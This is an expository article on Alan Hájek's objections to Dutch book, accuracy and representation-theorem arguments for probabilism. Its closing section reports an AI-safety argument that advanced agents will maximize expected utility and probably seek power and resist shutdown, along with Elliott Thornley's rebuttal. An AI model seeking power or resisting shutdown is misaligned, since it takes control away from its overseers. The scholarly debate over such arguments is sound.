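# Alan Hájek on probabilism, Dutch books and regularity

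## Degrees of belief and the classic Dutch book argument

Probabilism is the thesis that beliefs come in degrees and that rationality requires these degrees to obey the axioms of probability. It is a founding assumption of Bayesian epistemology, which studies how evidence should change a person's confidence, and of most decision theory, which studies how confidence and desire together should guide choice. The best-known argument for it grew out of "Truth and Probability", a 1926 paper by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey remarked that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief broke the axioms. The bettor would offer that person a set of bets, each acceptable to them on its own, that together guarantee them a loss. Philosophers now call such a set a Dutch book.

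Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, writes on the foundations of probability and decision theory. He holds that the Dutch book argument and its main rivals are invalid as usually stated, and he has tried to repair some of them. He criticised the Dutch book argument in "Scotching Dutch Books?" (2005) and extended the criticism to three other arguments in "Arguments For—Or Against—Probabilism?" (2008). He and Lina Eriksson wrote "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), on what it is to have a degree of belief. His survey "Dutch Book Arguments" (2009) covers the whole family of betting arguments. He turned to regularity, the further demand that every possible proposition get a probability above zero, in "Is Strict Coherence Coherent?" (2012) and in "Staying Regular?", a talk and manuscript.

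### Credences and the axioms

A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 has credence 1 in it; someone who thinks a tossed coin is as likely to land heads as tails has credence 1/2 in heads. The axioms that probabilism imposes on these numbers come from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov (1933). For the roll of a fair die they work like this:

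1. Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0. A credence that the die lands six may be 1/6, or even 0, but not −1/6.
2. Normalization: P(T) = 1 for any tautology T. "The die lands six or it does not" gets credence 1.
3. Finite additivity: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. "Five or six" gets 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

Normalization and additivity together fix the credence in a negation. Since "A or not A" is a tautology, and A and not A cannot both be true, P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms and incoherent otherwise.

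Coherence is a weak requirement, because the probability axioms constrain how credences fit together but barely constrain what they should be. Hájek's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), gives the example of someone who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, and who can still be perfectly coherent.

Probabilism governs only the credences an agent holds at one time. Most Bayesians add conditional probabilities and a rule for changing credences, called conditionalization. The conditional probability of A given B is P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. For example, the probability that the die landed one, given that it landed odd, is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. Under conditionalization, an agent who learns B, and nothing stronger, should adopt her old probabilities conditional on B as her new credences. If she learns that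 the die landed odd, her credence that it landed one should rise from 1/6 to 1/3.

Decision theory combines credences with utilities, which are numbers that measure how much an agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will occur. A ticket worth 6 units of utility if the die lands six, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 1/6 × 6 + 5/6 × 0 = 1. An agent who maximizes expected utility would buy the ticket for less than 1 unit and sell it for more. Her fair price is 1 unit, at which she is equally willing to buy or sell.

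### A forecaster who loses ten cents

Suppose a weather forecaster has credence 0.2 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.7 that it will not. Her credences add up to 0.9, but the probability axioms require them to add up to 1. Suppose also that she values money in a straightforward way and her credences set her fair prices. She will then sell, for 20 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains and, for 70 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry. If a customer buys both, the forecaster takes in 90 cents and must pay out $1 on exactly one of the bets, so she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

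| Her result, in cents | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, sold for 20 | −80 | +20 |
| Bet on no rain, sold for 70 | +70 | −30 |
| Both together | −10 | −10 |

The customer doesn't need to know anything about the weather. If the forecaster had erred in the other direction, with credences of 0.4 and 0.7, the customer would have sold her the two bets for $1.10 and paid her back $1.

Nobody is sure where the name "Dutch book" comes from. One story traces it to canny Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century, which Hájek treats as speculation in *Dutch Book Arguments*. The phrase was in print by 1955. The roles are reversed from those at a racetrack, where the bookmaker posts the odds. In the philosophers' story, the victim posts the odds and the "bookie" exploits them.

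The Dutch book theorem generalizes the example: for any betting prices that violate the axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss. The heart of the proof concerns additivity. Let A and B exclude each other, and let the agent's prices for $1 bets on A, on B and on "A or B" be p, q and r. Suppose first that r is less than p + q. The bookie sells her the bets on A and on B, and buys from her the bet on "A or B". She has paid p + q and received r, so she is down p + q − r before anything happens. Nothing that happens afterwards can help her:

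- If A is true, she collects $1 on A and pays $1 on "A or B".
- If B is true, she collects $1 on B and pays $1 on "A or B".
- If neither is true, no money moves.

If r is greater than p + q, the bookie reverses every transaction and she is down r − (p + q) instead.

A single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for an agent who violates either of the other two axioms. If her price for a bet on a tautology is below $1, she will sell the bet for less than the $1 she must then pay out. If her price is above $1, she will buy the bet for more than the $1 it returns. If her price for some bet is negative, she will pay someone to take it. She will then owe that person $1 if the bet wins and nothing if it loses, so she loses at least what she paid.

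Either step could apply to the forecaster, because her price for "rain or no rain" is not yet specified. If it is $1, she violates additivity, and if it is 90 cents, she satisfies additivity but violates normalization. She loses 10 cents either way, so the customer does not need to know that price.

### Why the argument needs a converse

The theorem does not rule out that coherent agents are just as exposed to a sure loss, in which case exposure would be no reason to be coherent. Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule, since those who follow it will die too.

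The converse theorem fills the gap. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955: if betting prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. A short proof uses expected values. Let an agent with coherent credences P make finitely many bets at her fair prices. A bet on A with a stake of s dollars costs her s × P(A) and pays s if A is true, so its expected value, net of the price, is

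s × P(A) − s × P(A) = 0.

A negative s covers the bets that she sells. If her credences are coherent, the expected value of a finite set of bets is the sum of their separate expected values, so the whole set also has expected value zero. That expected value is an average of the set's net results in each case, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the set lost money in every case, the average would be negative, not zero. So in at least one case the agent does not lose money.

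If the forecaster's credences had been 0.2 and 0.8, the same customer would have paid her 20 cents and 80 cents for the two bets and collected $1, so neither would have gained or lost money. The forecaster can still lose on a single bet. If she sells only the bet on rain, she loses 80 cents if it rains and gains 20 cents if it doesn't.

What the converse theorem establishes depends on what counts as a bet and as a "sure" loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of "nothing is both red and green all over". This is a necessary truth but not a tautology of propositional logic, so an agent could satisfy the axioms in their weakest form, bet against it, and be certain to lose. For the converse to hold, either the axioms must require credence 1 in more than tautologies, or "sure loss" must be defined more narrowly.

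David Lewis showed that an agent who plans to update by any rule other than conditionalization is open to a Dutch book with bets placed at different times, and Brian Skyrms proved a converse. Hájek points out that someone who violates additivity but always conditionalizes is open to a Dutch book according to the theorem for additivity, yet immune according to the converse for conditionalization. Each converse therefore needs a further restriction, that the agent obeys all the other norms, and it isn't obvious how to state this precisely. The problem is smaller for the basic axioms, because Kemeny and Lehman considered only restricted systems of finitely many bets.

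### The argument, premise by premise

With the mathematics in place, the standard argument for probabilism runs as follows:

1. An agent's credences match her betting prices.
2. If her betting prices violate the axioms, there is a Dutch book of bets at those prices.
3. If there is such a Dutch book, she is open to a loss come what may.
4. An agent who is open to such a loss is irrational.

It follows that an agent with incoherent credences is irrational. The converse theorem should also be a premise, though presentations often omit it. The agent is an ideal one who sees every logical consequence of her beliefs; nobody expects a human to give credence 1 to every logical truth.

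The claim that credences match betting prices is the most contested, and Eriksson and Hájek deny that credences can be reduced to betting prices. The claim is also hard to justify for the forecaster, whose credences are 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. If she weighs only the payout of the $1 bet on rain, its value is 0.2 × $1 + 0.7 × $0, or 20 cents. If she weighs her net result from selling the bet at that price, she gets 0.7 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = −2 cents, so the sale looks slightly bad to her. The two calculations agree only when her credences in rain and in no rain sum to 1. As Brian Hedden pointed out in 2013, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts, the usual rule for fair bets already assumes that the credence in a negation is 1 minus the credence in the proposition, which is a good part of what the argument was meant to prove. A defender can keep the argument going by stipulating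 that credence 0.2 means valuing the $1 bet at 20 cents, but the link between credence and price is then an assumption about the agent, not a result of expected utility theory.

The Dutch book argument concerns a fault that an agent could in principle find by reasoning about her own credences. The claim that she would lose "come what may" is easy to misread as a prediction that she will lose money. The argument requires no actual bookie, and a bumbling or kindly one could stumble on the same bets as a malicious one. Superior information is also not enough for a Dutch book. A bookie who has seen tomorrow's weather can take money from a coherent forecaster, but the same bets would not lose her money in every possible kind of weather.

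Read literally, the Dutch book argument shows that incoherence is a practical fault, a standing liability to lose money. But that liability may never matter. An incoherent agent may live among people who would not exploit her, and she can refuse any bet she doesn't like. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1976) tried to answer this objection by starting from forced betting, where an agent must post odds and an opponent then chooses the bets. But few people are ever in that position, and even then the prudent odds to post may differ from their real degrees of confidence. David Christensen, who doubts that money is the point, imagined Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone with incoherent credences. Incoherence would then be unwise, but this would not show that anything is wrong with incoherent beliefs as beliefs. Probabilists want the stronger conclusion that incoherence is an epistemic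 failing, and a threat of loss does not establish it.

Ramsey's text also suggests another reading, on which the lost money only illustrates an inconsistency. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", and called this absurd. He mentions the bettor who makes a book against such a person only afterwards. Skyrms and Brad Armendt have defended this version. Armendt calls the defect "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time. If the forecaster sells both of her bets, she promises a customer $1 tomorrow whether or not it rains. She values that promise at 90 cents when it is described as two bets, but presumably at $1 when it is described as a certain dollar. She makes this mistake even if nobody trades with her, so she can no longer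 defend herself by saying that she would refuse the bets.

The reading fits some violations better than others. Susan Vineberg gives the example of a person who is not fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she has not heard of the proof. She violates the axioms if they require credence 1 in every necessary truth, but she has evaluated only one proposition, and it is hard to find the second, conflicting evaluation that a divided mind would have. The reading is more promising for violations of additivity, such as the forecaster's.

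Both readings still rest on the package principle, under which the value an agent attaches to a set of bets is the sum of the values she attaches to each bet alone. Without it, the forecaster could agree to sell either bet at her stated price but deny agreeing to sell the pair for 90 cents. The proof for additivity needs the principle because it combines three bets, whereas the proofs for non-negativity and normalization use only single bets.

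The principle sometimes fails for ordinary money. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home may reasonably be willing to risk $2 on either of two bets, but not on both. The usual remedy is to let the bets pay in utility instead of dollars, so that the payoffs already reflect the value of the bus fare. This remedy assumes that the utilities of the separate bets add up when she holds them together.

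## Sure gains and better guesses: Hájek's mirror-image objections

The forecaster lost 10 cents because she sold both of her bets. She would have been just as willing to buy them at the same prices. She would then have paid 20 cents for the bet on rain and 70 cents for the bet on no rain, and collected $1 on exactly one of them, for a gain of 10 cents whether or not it rained. Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech book (a Good Book in his 2005 paper). The agent considers each bet fair, and together they guarantee her a gain.

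The Dutch book theorem implies that every incoherent agent is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Swapping "buy" and "sell" throughout those bets turns the sure loss into a sure gain. The converse also carries over, because a coherent agent's fair bets have a total expected value of zero, which rules out a guaranteed gain as well as a guaranteed loss.

Someone could argue that rationality requires incoherence, because only incoherent agents can make a sure gain from bets they consider fair and it is irrational to forgo such gains. Hájek doesn't believe this, but he points out that the argument has the same form as the Dutch book argument and rests on an equally true theorem, which he calls a mirror-image theorem. If incoherence makes both sure losses and sure gains possible, the sure losses alone cannot establish probabilism.

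One reply is that the world contains more exploiters than benefactors. Perhaps it does, but Hájek holds that probabilism should not dictate what an agent believes about such contingent matters. He compares the bare possibility of exploitation to that of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice can die painfully there, but that is hardly a reason to stay away.

### Bets that are better than fair

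Hájek's own repair starts from the fact that people don't insist on exactly fair prices. An agent who values a bet at 25 cents will buy it for 20. The argument should therefore cover all the bets an agent finds fair or better than fair.

Suppose a second forecaster has the coherent credences 0.25 in rain and 0.75 in no rain. She can buy the same two bets at 20 and 70 cents, each of which she considers a bargain, and she gains 10 cents whatever happens. So coherent agents can now make sure gains too. They still can't be led into a sure loss, because each bet a coherent agent accepts has an expected value of zero or more according to her own credences, so the proof of the converse theorem still holds.

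| Bets considered | Agent | Sure loss possible? | Sure gain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly fair | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly fair | Coherent | No | No |
| Fair or better | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Fair or better | Coherent | No | Yes |

The repair breaks the symmetry but doesn't fully save the argument. An incoherent agent who foresees both offers can still accept the Czech book and refuse the Dutch one. Avoiding sure losses is also a modest achievement. Hájek notes that a sure loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. A person can even seem blameless for accepting a sure loss. Before chemists knew what water was made of, a sensible person could doubt that it was H₂O. Yet on the common view that water is necessarily H₂O, a bet against it could not have won.

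On the alternative reading, the lost money only dramatizes an inconsistency in the agent's evaluations. Defenders of this reading need a different converse theorem, one showing that coherent agents never have inconsistent attitudes of this kind. The known converse shows only that coherent agents are safe from sure losses, and Hájek knows of no theorem that supplies the rest. He also doubts that the fault is inconsistency. Putting two prices on one thing might be mere inconstancy, the opposite of the consistency people praise in a golfer. And logically equivalent sentences are still distinct, so an agent who prices them differently may only have missed a logical connection. He allows that this doubt may not matter much if either failing falls short of ideal rationality.

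Both readings also rely on the package principle, and Hájek describes a case in which it fails even if the bets pay in utility. He is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics. Suppose a bet that pays $1 if Labour wins is worth 90 cents to him on its own, and a bet that pays $1 if his wife is in a good mood is worth 60 cents on its own. The package principle implies that the pair is worth $1.50 to him. But betting on Labour makes it less likely that his wife is in a good mood, so he can reasonably refuse to pay that much.

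A defender might consider only bets that don't interfere with one another. The Dutch book theorem would then be false, since an agent might violate the axioms only for propositions whose bets do interfere. The principle faces a more serious problem with infinite sets of bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and that Eve will be expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all, she will be expelled.

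David Christensen tried to remove the practical element. On his account, an agent's credences "sanction as fair" certain bets, whether or not she would ever make them, and her beliefs are defective if they sanction bets that together guarantee a loss. Susan Vineberg objected that "sanctioning" is vague, and that attempts to make it precise bring preferences back in. Christensen had questioned whether being more confident in P than in "P or Q" is fundamentally a defect in someone's preferences. It looks like a defect in how she represents the world, which suggests judging credences by how well they fit the facts.

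### Calibration and accuracy

One measure of fit is calibration. An agent is perfectly calibrated if 20% of the propositions to which she gives credence 0.2 are true, and likewise for her other credences. Bas van Fraassen (1983) and Abner Shimony (1988) tried to show that incoherence leads to poor calibration. Suppose someone has credence 0.45 in rain and 0.45 in no rain. Half of these propositions are true whatever the weather, so the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5 are better calibrated than hers. But the incoherent credences 0.48 and 0.48 are also better calibrated than hers, so Hájek's objection applies again. The philosopher James Joyce explains in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) why calibration is a dubious goal in any case. Credences of 0.5 in rain and in no rain are always perfectly calibrated. If it rains, credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain are closer to the truth but less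 well calibrated.

Joyce's own argument, first published in 1998, appeals to accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood. A common penalty for missing the ideal is squared error, also called the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If it rains, the forecaster's penalty is (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13. If it stays dry, her penalty is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

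| Credence in rain, in no rain | Coherent? | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.70 | No | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.22, 0.72 | No | 1.1268 | 0.1268 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Yes | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The coherent pair has a lower penalty in both kinds of weather, so it accuracy-dominates the forecaster's. The reason is clear if each pair is plotted as a point on a plane. The two possible truths are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between them. The point on that line nearest to the forecaster's is (0.25, 0.75). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from either truth to the forecaster's point is larger than the squared distance to the nearest point by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

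Every point between hers and the line is also more accurate than hers whatever happens, including the incoherent (0.22, 0.72). So accuracy has a mirror-image theorem too, that for any incoherent credences, other incoherent credences are more accurate whatever happens. The forecaster therefore has a reason to change her credences, but so far no reason to make them coherent. If coherent credences could be dominated too, making hers coherent would not protect her from domination. Joyce needs a converse theorem, that nothing dominates coherent credences. He claimed this in 1998 but later conceded that he had not adequately defended it.

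The converse is true for squared error. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is p. She expects a penalty of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² for having credence x in rain. The slope of this function is 2(x − p), so it is smallest at x = p, and the same reasoning applies to no rain. A coherent agent therefore expects every other set of credences to do worse than her own. She would have to expect a rival set to do better if it had a lower penalty in every case, so no such rival exists.

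The result depends on squaring the errors. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, the forecaster scores 1.5 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't, and so does the coherent pair (0.25, 0.75). With a fair die, the coherent credences do worse. Credence 1/6 in each face gets a penalty of 5/6 + 5 × 1/6 = 5/3 however the die lands, while credence 0 in every face gets a penalty of only 1, although some face has to come up. Paul Horwich and Patrick Maher have defended this absolute measure. Joyce's 1998 conditions excluded it, but one of them was a convexity condition, and Maher pointed out that Joyce's reasoning supported only a weaker version of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Maher also proved that the weaker version is not enough for the argument.

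### Joyce's theorem and the charge of circularity

Joyce's 2009 theorem requires much less of a measure. Its penalties must be finite and vary continuously with the credences, and moving all the credences closer to the truth must lower the penalty. The measure must also satisfy Coherent Admissibility. As this condition was printed, no rival set of credences may do at least as well as a coherent set in every case and better in some. Joyce later added a note that the clause "and better in some" should be deleted. The corrected condition is stronger, because it also forbids a rival that ties with a coherent set in every case.

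The correction matters because the theorem would be false under the printed condition. For rain and no rain, the absolute measure satisfies that condition, because any pair's two penalties add up to 2, so no pair can do better than another in one case without doing worse in the other. For the same reason, no incoherent pair is dominated. The corrected condition excludes the measure because (0.2, 0.7) and (0.25, 0.75) tie.

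Joyce proves the general theorem with a fixed-point argument, but for two propositions continuity is enough. The coherent point (0.3, 0.7) beats the forecaster if it rains and loses to her if it doesn't, and the results are reversed at (0.2, 0.8). Suppose that no point on the line between them beats her in both cases. Then every point on it fails to beat her in at least one case, and by continuity some point fails in both. That point is a coherent pair that does no better than her incoherent one whether or not it rains, which corrected Coherent Admissibility rules out. So some coherent point beats her in both cases.

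The other half of the theorem, that coherent credences are never dominated, just restates Coherent Admissibility, as Joyce himself says. Hájek objects that this begs the question, because Joyce has built into his definition of a reasonable measure what was supposed to be a discovery about coherent credences. Joyce replies that he requires only that coherent credences be permissible, and that an opponent would have to take the extreme view that some coherent credences are forbidden before any evidence is in.

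He backs this up with an argument from objective chances. For any coherent credences, such as 0.25 in rain and 0.75 in no rain, someone could learn that these are the objective chances and learn nothing else that bears on the weather. By David Lewis's Principal Principle, the only rational credences for her would then be those that match the chances. But if a rival set of credences were sure to do at least as well, she could rationally adopt it instead. So on any reasonable measure, no rival is sure to do at least as well as the coherent credences.

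Hájek answers that not all coherent credences could be chances. People have credences about the chances themselves, and it isn't obvious that chances apply to such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests extending the point to ethics and mathematics. A person can be 75% confident that eating meat is wrong, but there is presumably no 75% chance that it is. Joyce has a partial answer, which works for measures that depend only on credences and truth-values. On such a measure, (0.25, 0.75) gets the same scores for an ethical claim and its negation as for a biased coin, and the coin can have the required chances. But Joyce's theorem also covers measures that treat some subjects differently from others, and for those Hájek's objection still has force.

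The same encyclopedia article describes an awkward parallel to the chance argument. Suppose a mischievous god convinces the forecaster that her incoherent credences are the only rational response to her evidence. If she should then keep them, the same reasoning shows that no rival dominates them on any reasonable measure, which contradicts the other half of Joyce's theorem. One could reply that she should ignore advice to hold incoherent credences, but only after establishing probabilism.

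Hájek, Franz Huber and Aaron Bronfman independently raised a different problem, which is that there are many reasonable measures of accuracy, and coherent credences that dominate the forecaster's on one measure may not dominate them on another. Joyce illustrates this with two theories of well-being. Both imply that a Bostonian would be better off somewhere in Australia, but the first ranks Sydney above Boston and Coober Pedy below it, while the second ranks Coober Pedy above Boston and Sydney below it. It doesn't follow that she should move to Australia. Joyce replies that the problem disappears if only one measure is correct in any given context, and he favours the Brier score when only accuracy matters.

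### Pettigrew's version and its critics

Richard Pettigrew's *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2018) summarizes the argument of his 2016 book, which takes up that option. He holds that the epistemic value of credences is their closeness to the ideal ones, and he argues that squared distance is the right way to measure it. The converse follows from this measure, so he does not need Coherent Admissibility as a premise. The Australian problem does not arise because he uses only one measure.

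Pettigrew also weakens the principle that dominated options are irrational. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), an option is irrational only if it is dominated by an option that is not itself even weakly dominated. This deals directly with the mirror-image objection. The pair (0.22, 0.72) dominates the forecaster's pair but is itself dominated, so it gives no reason to call hers irrational. The pair (0.25, 0.75) does give a reason, because it dominates hers and nothing dominates it.

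The dispute is now over which measure to use. Most current versions allow any continuous measure that is strictly proper, meaning that a coherent agent always expects her own credences to score best. The dominance theorem and its converse hold for all such measures. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) builds on the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of beliefs is. But to argue for strict propriety, Joyce again assumes that any coherent credences could be the only rational response to some evidence. Hájek's objection therefore applies here too, though Pettigrew has defended Joyce against it.

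In 2023 J. Robert G. Williams and Pettigrew argued for strict propriety in a different way, which gives calibration a limited role again. If an agent must give the same credence to every proposition on a list, they argue, the most accurate credence is the proportion of the list that is true. Among continuous measures that add up the scores for each proposition, this principle picks out exactly the strictly proper ones. It excludes the absolute measure, which gives a total penalty of 1 to any equal credences in rain and no rain. The principle is plausible and doesn't mention coherence. But a determined sceptic could still object that it already counts credences of 0.45 in both rain and no rain as worse than 0.5 in both, whether or not it rains, which is one case of what the argument is meant to prove.

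Ben Levinstein objects to the adding-up assumption because how much a proposition matters can depend on how the world turns out. For example, facts about a particular person's happiness matter far more to someone in a world where the two fall in love. If the weights vary in this way, the measure is no longer strictly proper and the argument for probabilism fails.

We also cannot justify strict propriety simply by pointing to the practice of paying forecasters for honest reports. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) proves that a payment rule can encourage honesty at every degree of risk aversion only if it is so crude that it pays the same for a report of 0.2 as for one of 0.3. Strict propriety therefore needs a defence on epistemic grounds, though this result is no objection to Joyce, who uses scores to evaluate beliefs rather than to reward reports.

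The accuracy argument also applies only where accuracy is the aim. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this distinction for AI systems. A model that has only learned to predict text has no obligation to have coherent credences, but if a model aims at true beliefs, the argument applies to it as it does to people.

Corey Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, calls accuracy dominance the best and most popular argument for probabilism, but denies that a concern for truth is enough to support it. The geometry works only if every possible truth lies among the coherent points. If we add a world in which a contradiction is true, some incoherent credences are no longer dominated. A defender can exclude such worlds as impossible. But a world where water isn't H₂O is presumably impossible too, and if we also exclude that one, anyone who was less than certain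 about water's composition before the chemistry was done had dominated credences and was irrational. The two cases differ because logic can settle the first without evidence, while the second took experiments. Dethier concludes that the argument can succeed only with a premise about evidence as well as truth.

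## What choices reveal about beliefs: ideal agents and AI agents

The accuracy argument judges credences by the truth. The remaining argument that Hájek criticised in 2008 starts from an agent's preferences and works back to her credences. Its mathematical part is a representation theorem. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, give the typical form: if an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, there is a unique probability function p and a unique utility function u such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility according to p and u. (Uniqueness is approximate. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, and some versions leave p partly open.)

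The constraints concern preferences alone. One of them, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem shows how probabilities can be derived from such preferences. If an agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a die lands six, Savage takes her to be more confident of rain than of a six. Now suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 20 of them red, and she treats all the balls alike. If she is indifferent between winning the prize if it rains and winning it if she draws a red ball, her probability for rain must be 0.2.

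In *Betting on Theories* (1993), Patrick Maher used this kind of theorem to argue for probabilism. He holds that rational preferences satisfy the theorem's constraints, and that an agent's credences and utilities are the ones given by the best interpretation of her preferences. If all her preferences maximize expected utility relative to a probability function p and a utility function u, no interpretation could make better sense of them. So p gives her credences, and they obey the probability axioms.

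Hájek objects that an agent can fit a description without having the states it mentions. In a parody, he supposes that warring voodoo spirits live inside each person. A person prefers A to B when the spirits favouring A outnumber those favouring B. The transitivity of preference is easy to restate in terms of spirits, since "outnumber" is transitive too. Anyone with suitable preferences therefore acts as if she had such spirits, but nobody would conclude that rationality requires them.

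Meacham and Weisberg draw a comparison with a cash machine, which one could describe as a tireless bank teller. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who maximizes expected utility, then takes on Moriarty's beliefs and desires in place of his own but keeps all his old preferences. The representation theorem still assigns Holmes his old credences, although he no longer has them.

### A rival description of the same choices

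Maher could answer that voodoo is a poor way to interpret anyone's preferences. A rival interpretation that also uses degrees of belief is harder to dismiss. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences satisfying the constraints also fit degrees of belief that violate the probability axioms, unless one simply assumes the expected utility framework.

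Here is a simple version. Let an agent's degree of belief in each proposition be b = p², the square of the probability that the theorem assigns. For a fair coin she has 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails. She still has 1² = 1 in "heads or tails", so she violates additivity. Now suppose that when she chooses, she weights each utility by the square root of b. A bet that pays 10 units on heads and nothing on tails is then worth

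√0.25 × 10 + √0.25 × 0 = 5 units,

exactly what it is worth to an expected utility maximizer with credence 0.5 in heads. The square root undoes the squaring for every proposition, so the two agents make the same choices everywhere. If she had used the ordinary rule, she would have valued the bet at 2.5 units and the difference would have shown. Choices therefore constrain her credences and her choice rule together, and leave each open on its own.

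Every agent who meets the constraints can also be described as having incoherent credences. This is the mirror-image theorem for the representation argument. Someone could apply Maher's argument to that description and conclude that rationality requires incoherence.

Hájek's objection holds even if b and p differ only in notation, like two temperature scales. 20 °C is twice 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" is a fact about the scale, not about heat. If credences are like this, "credences should add up" is only advice about which scale to use, and ignoring it is no more irrational than using Fahrenheit. But probabilism was supposed to be a norm that people can violate. If the two agents do differ in what they believe, we can't tell from the theorem which of them we are looking at.

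Zynda accepts that representation theorems can support probabilism when combined with other arguments, such as one that p gives the simpler account of the agent. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen (2001) drops the idea that preferences define beliefs and treats defective preferences as symptoms of defective beliefs. This deals with Holmes, but inferring defective beliefs from defective preferences still requires a known link between the two. The usual link is the expected utility rule, which the square-root agent doesn't follow.

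Jason Konek examines theorems that start from comparisons of confidence, such as finding rain more likely than snow, rather than from preferences. But squaring leaves all those comparisons unchanged, so the theorems can't rule out b either.

### Credence as a primitive concept

Eriksson and Hájek argue that credences are not betting prices or anything else we can read off preferences. The loyal owner of a sports team may think that it will probably lose and still refuse to bet against it at any price. A theory based on all his preferences, not just his bets, can allow for his loyalty. But it fails for a Zen monk who is sure that one mountain exists and another does not, and who is indifferent among all things. The monk has credences but no preferences that could reveal them. Such a monk only has to be possible, not real, because the dispute is about what a credence is.

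One could reply that his states count as credences because such states usually guide people's choices, even though his don't. This preserves a general connection between belief and choice, but Maher needs a tighter one, in which each agent's own preferences fix her credences.

Eriksson and Hájek warn against relying on another defense of the theory, which is that it covers only ideal agents and the owner and the monk are not ideal. Ordinary people have credences too, and a theory that is true only of ideal agents does not explain what those credences are. Asking what prices someone would post if she became ideal doesn't help, since the change might also alter her confidence. And if being ideal includes being coherent, the argument for probabilism assumes its conclusion.

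They propose to treat credence as a primitive concept, meaning one that isn't defined in simpler terms. We then understand it through its role in a theory, much as we understand points through their role in geometry.

This fits what Hájek regards as the best reason for probabilism, which is that a fruitful theory of decision and confirmation rests on it. Suppose a scientist has credence 0.3 in a hypothesis H that entails some observation E. By the definition of conditional probability, her credence in H given E is P(H) / P(E). Observing E therefore raises her credence in H to 0.5 if her credence in E was 0.6, and to 0.75 if it was only 0.4. So the theory explains why surprising predictions confirm a hypothesis more strongly when they come true. She can also combine the same credences with utilities to work out which experiments are worth running.

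In principle a critic could rebuild all this with b, by requiring √b(A or B) = √b(A) + √b(B) when A and B can't both be true. Fruitfulness favours p over b only because p's formulas are simpler. Fruitfulness also doesn't show that everyone who violates the axioms is irrational, since a successful theory can include idealizations that nobody is obliged to meet.

How much this matters depends on how people use the ideal agent. Philosophers use it as a norm when they criticise the forecaster because her credences add up to 0.9. Economists and psychologists use it as a description when they claim that people maximize expected utility. Against that claim, Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people would cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. Theorists can also use the ideal agent as a model that they know is false in detail, the way an engineer ignores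 friction in a first estimate. Fruitfulness most directly supports using the ideal agent as a model. Using it as a norm requires a further premise about how people ought to think, and using it as a description requires evidence about the agents it describes.

### Must advanced AI maximize expected utility?

A well-known argument in AI safety uses the norm to predict how advanced AI agents will behave. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reconstructs it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In that debate, an agent is "coherent" if it can be described as an expected utility maximizer, which requires much more than obeying the probability axioms. The first premise, based on supposed theorems, is that any agent who can't be described this way is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse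 in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI agents won't pursue dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that they can be described as expected utility maximizers. People who give this argument often add that such agents would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. Savage's theorem and the earlier one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern do not mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

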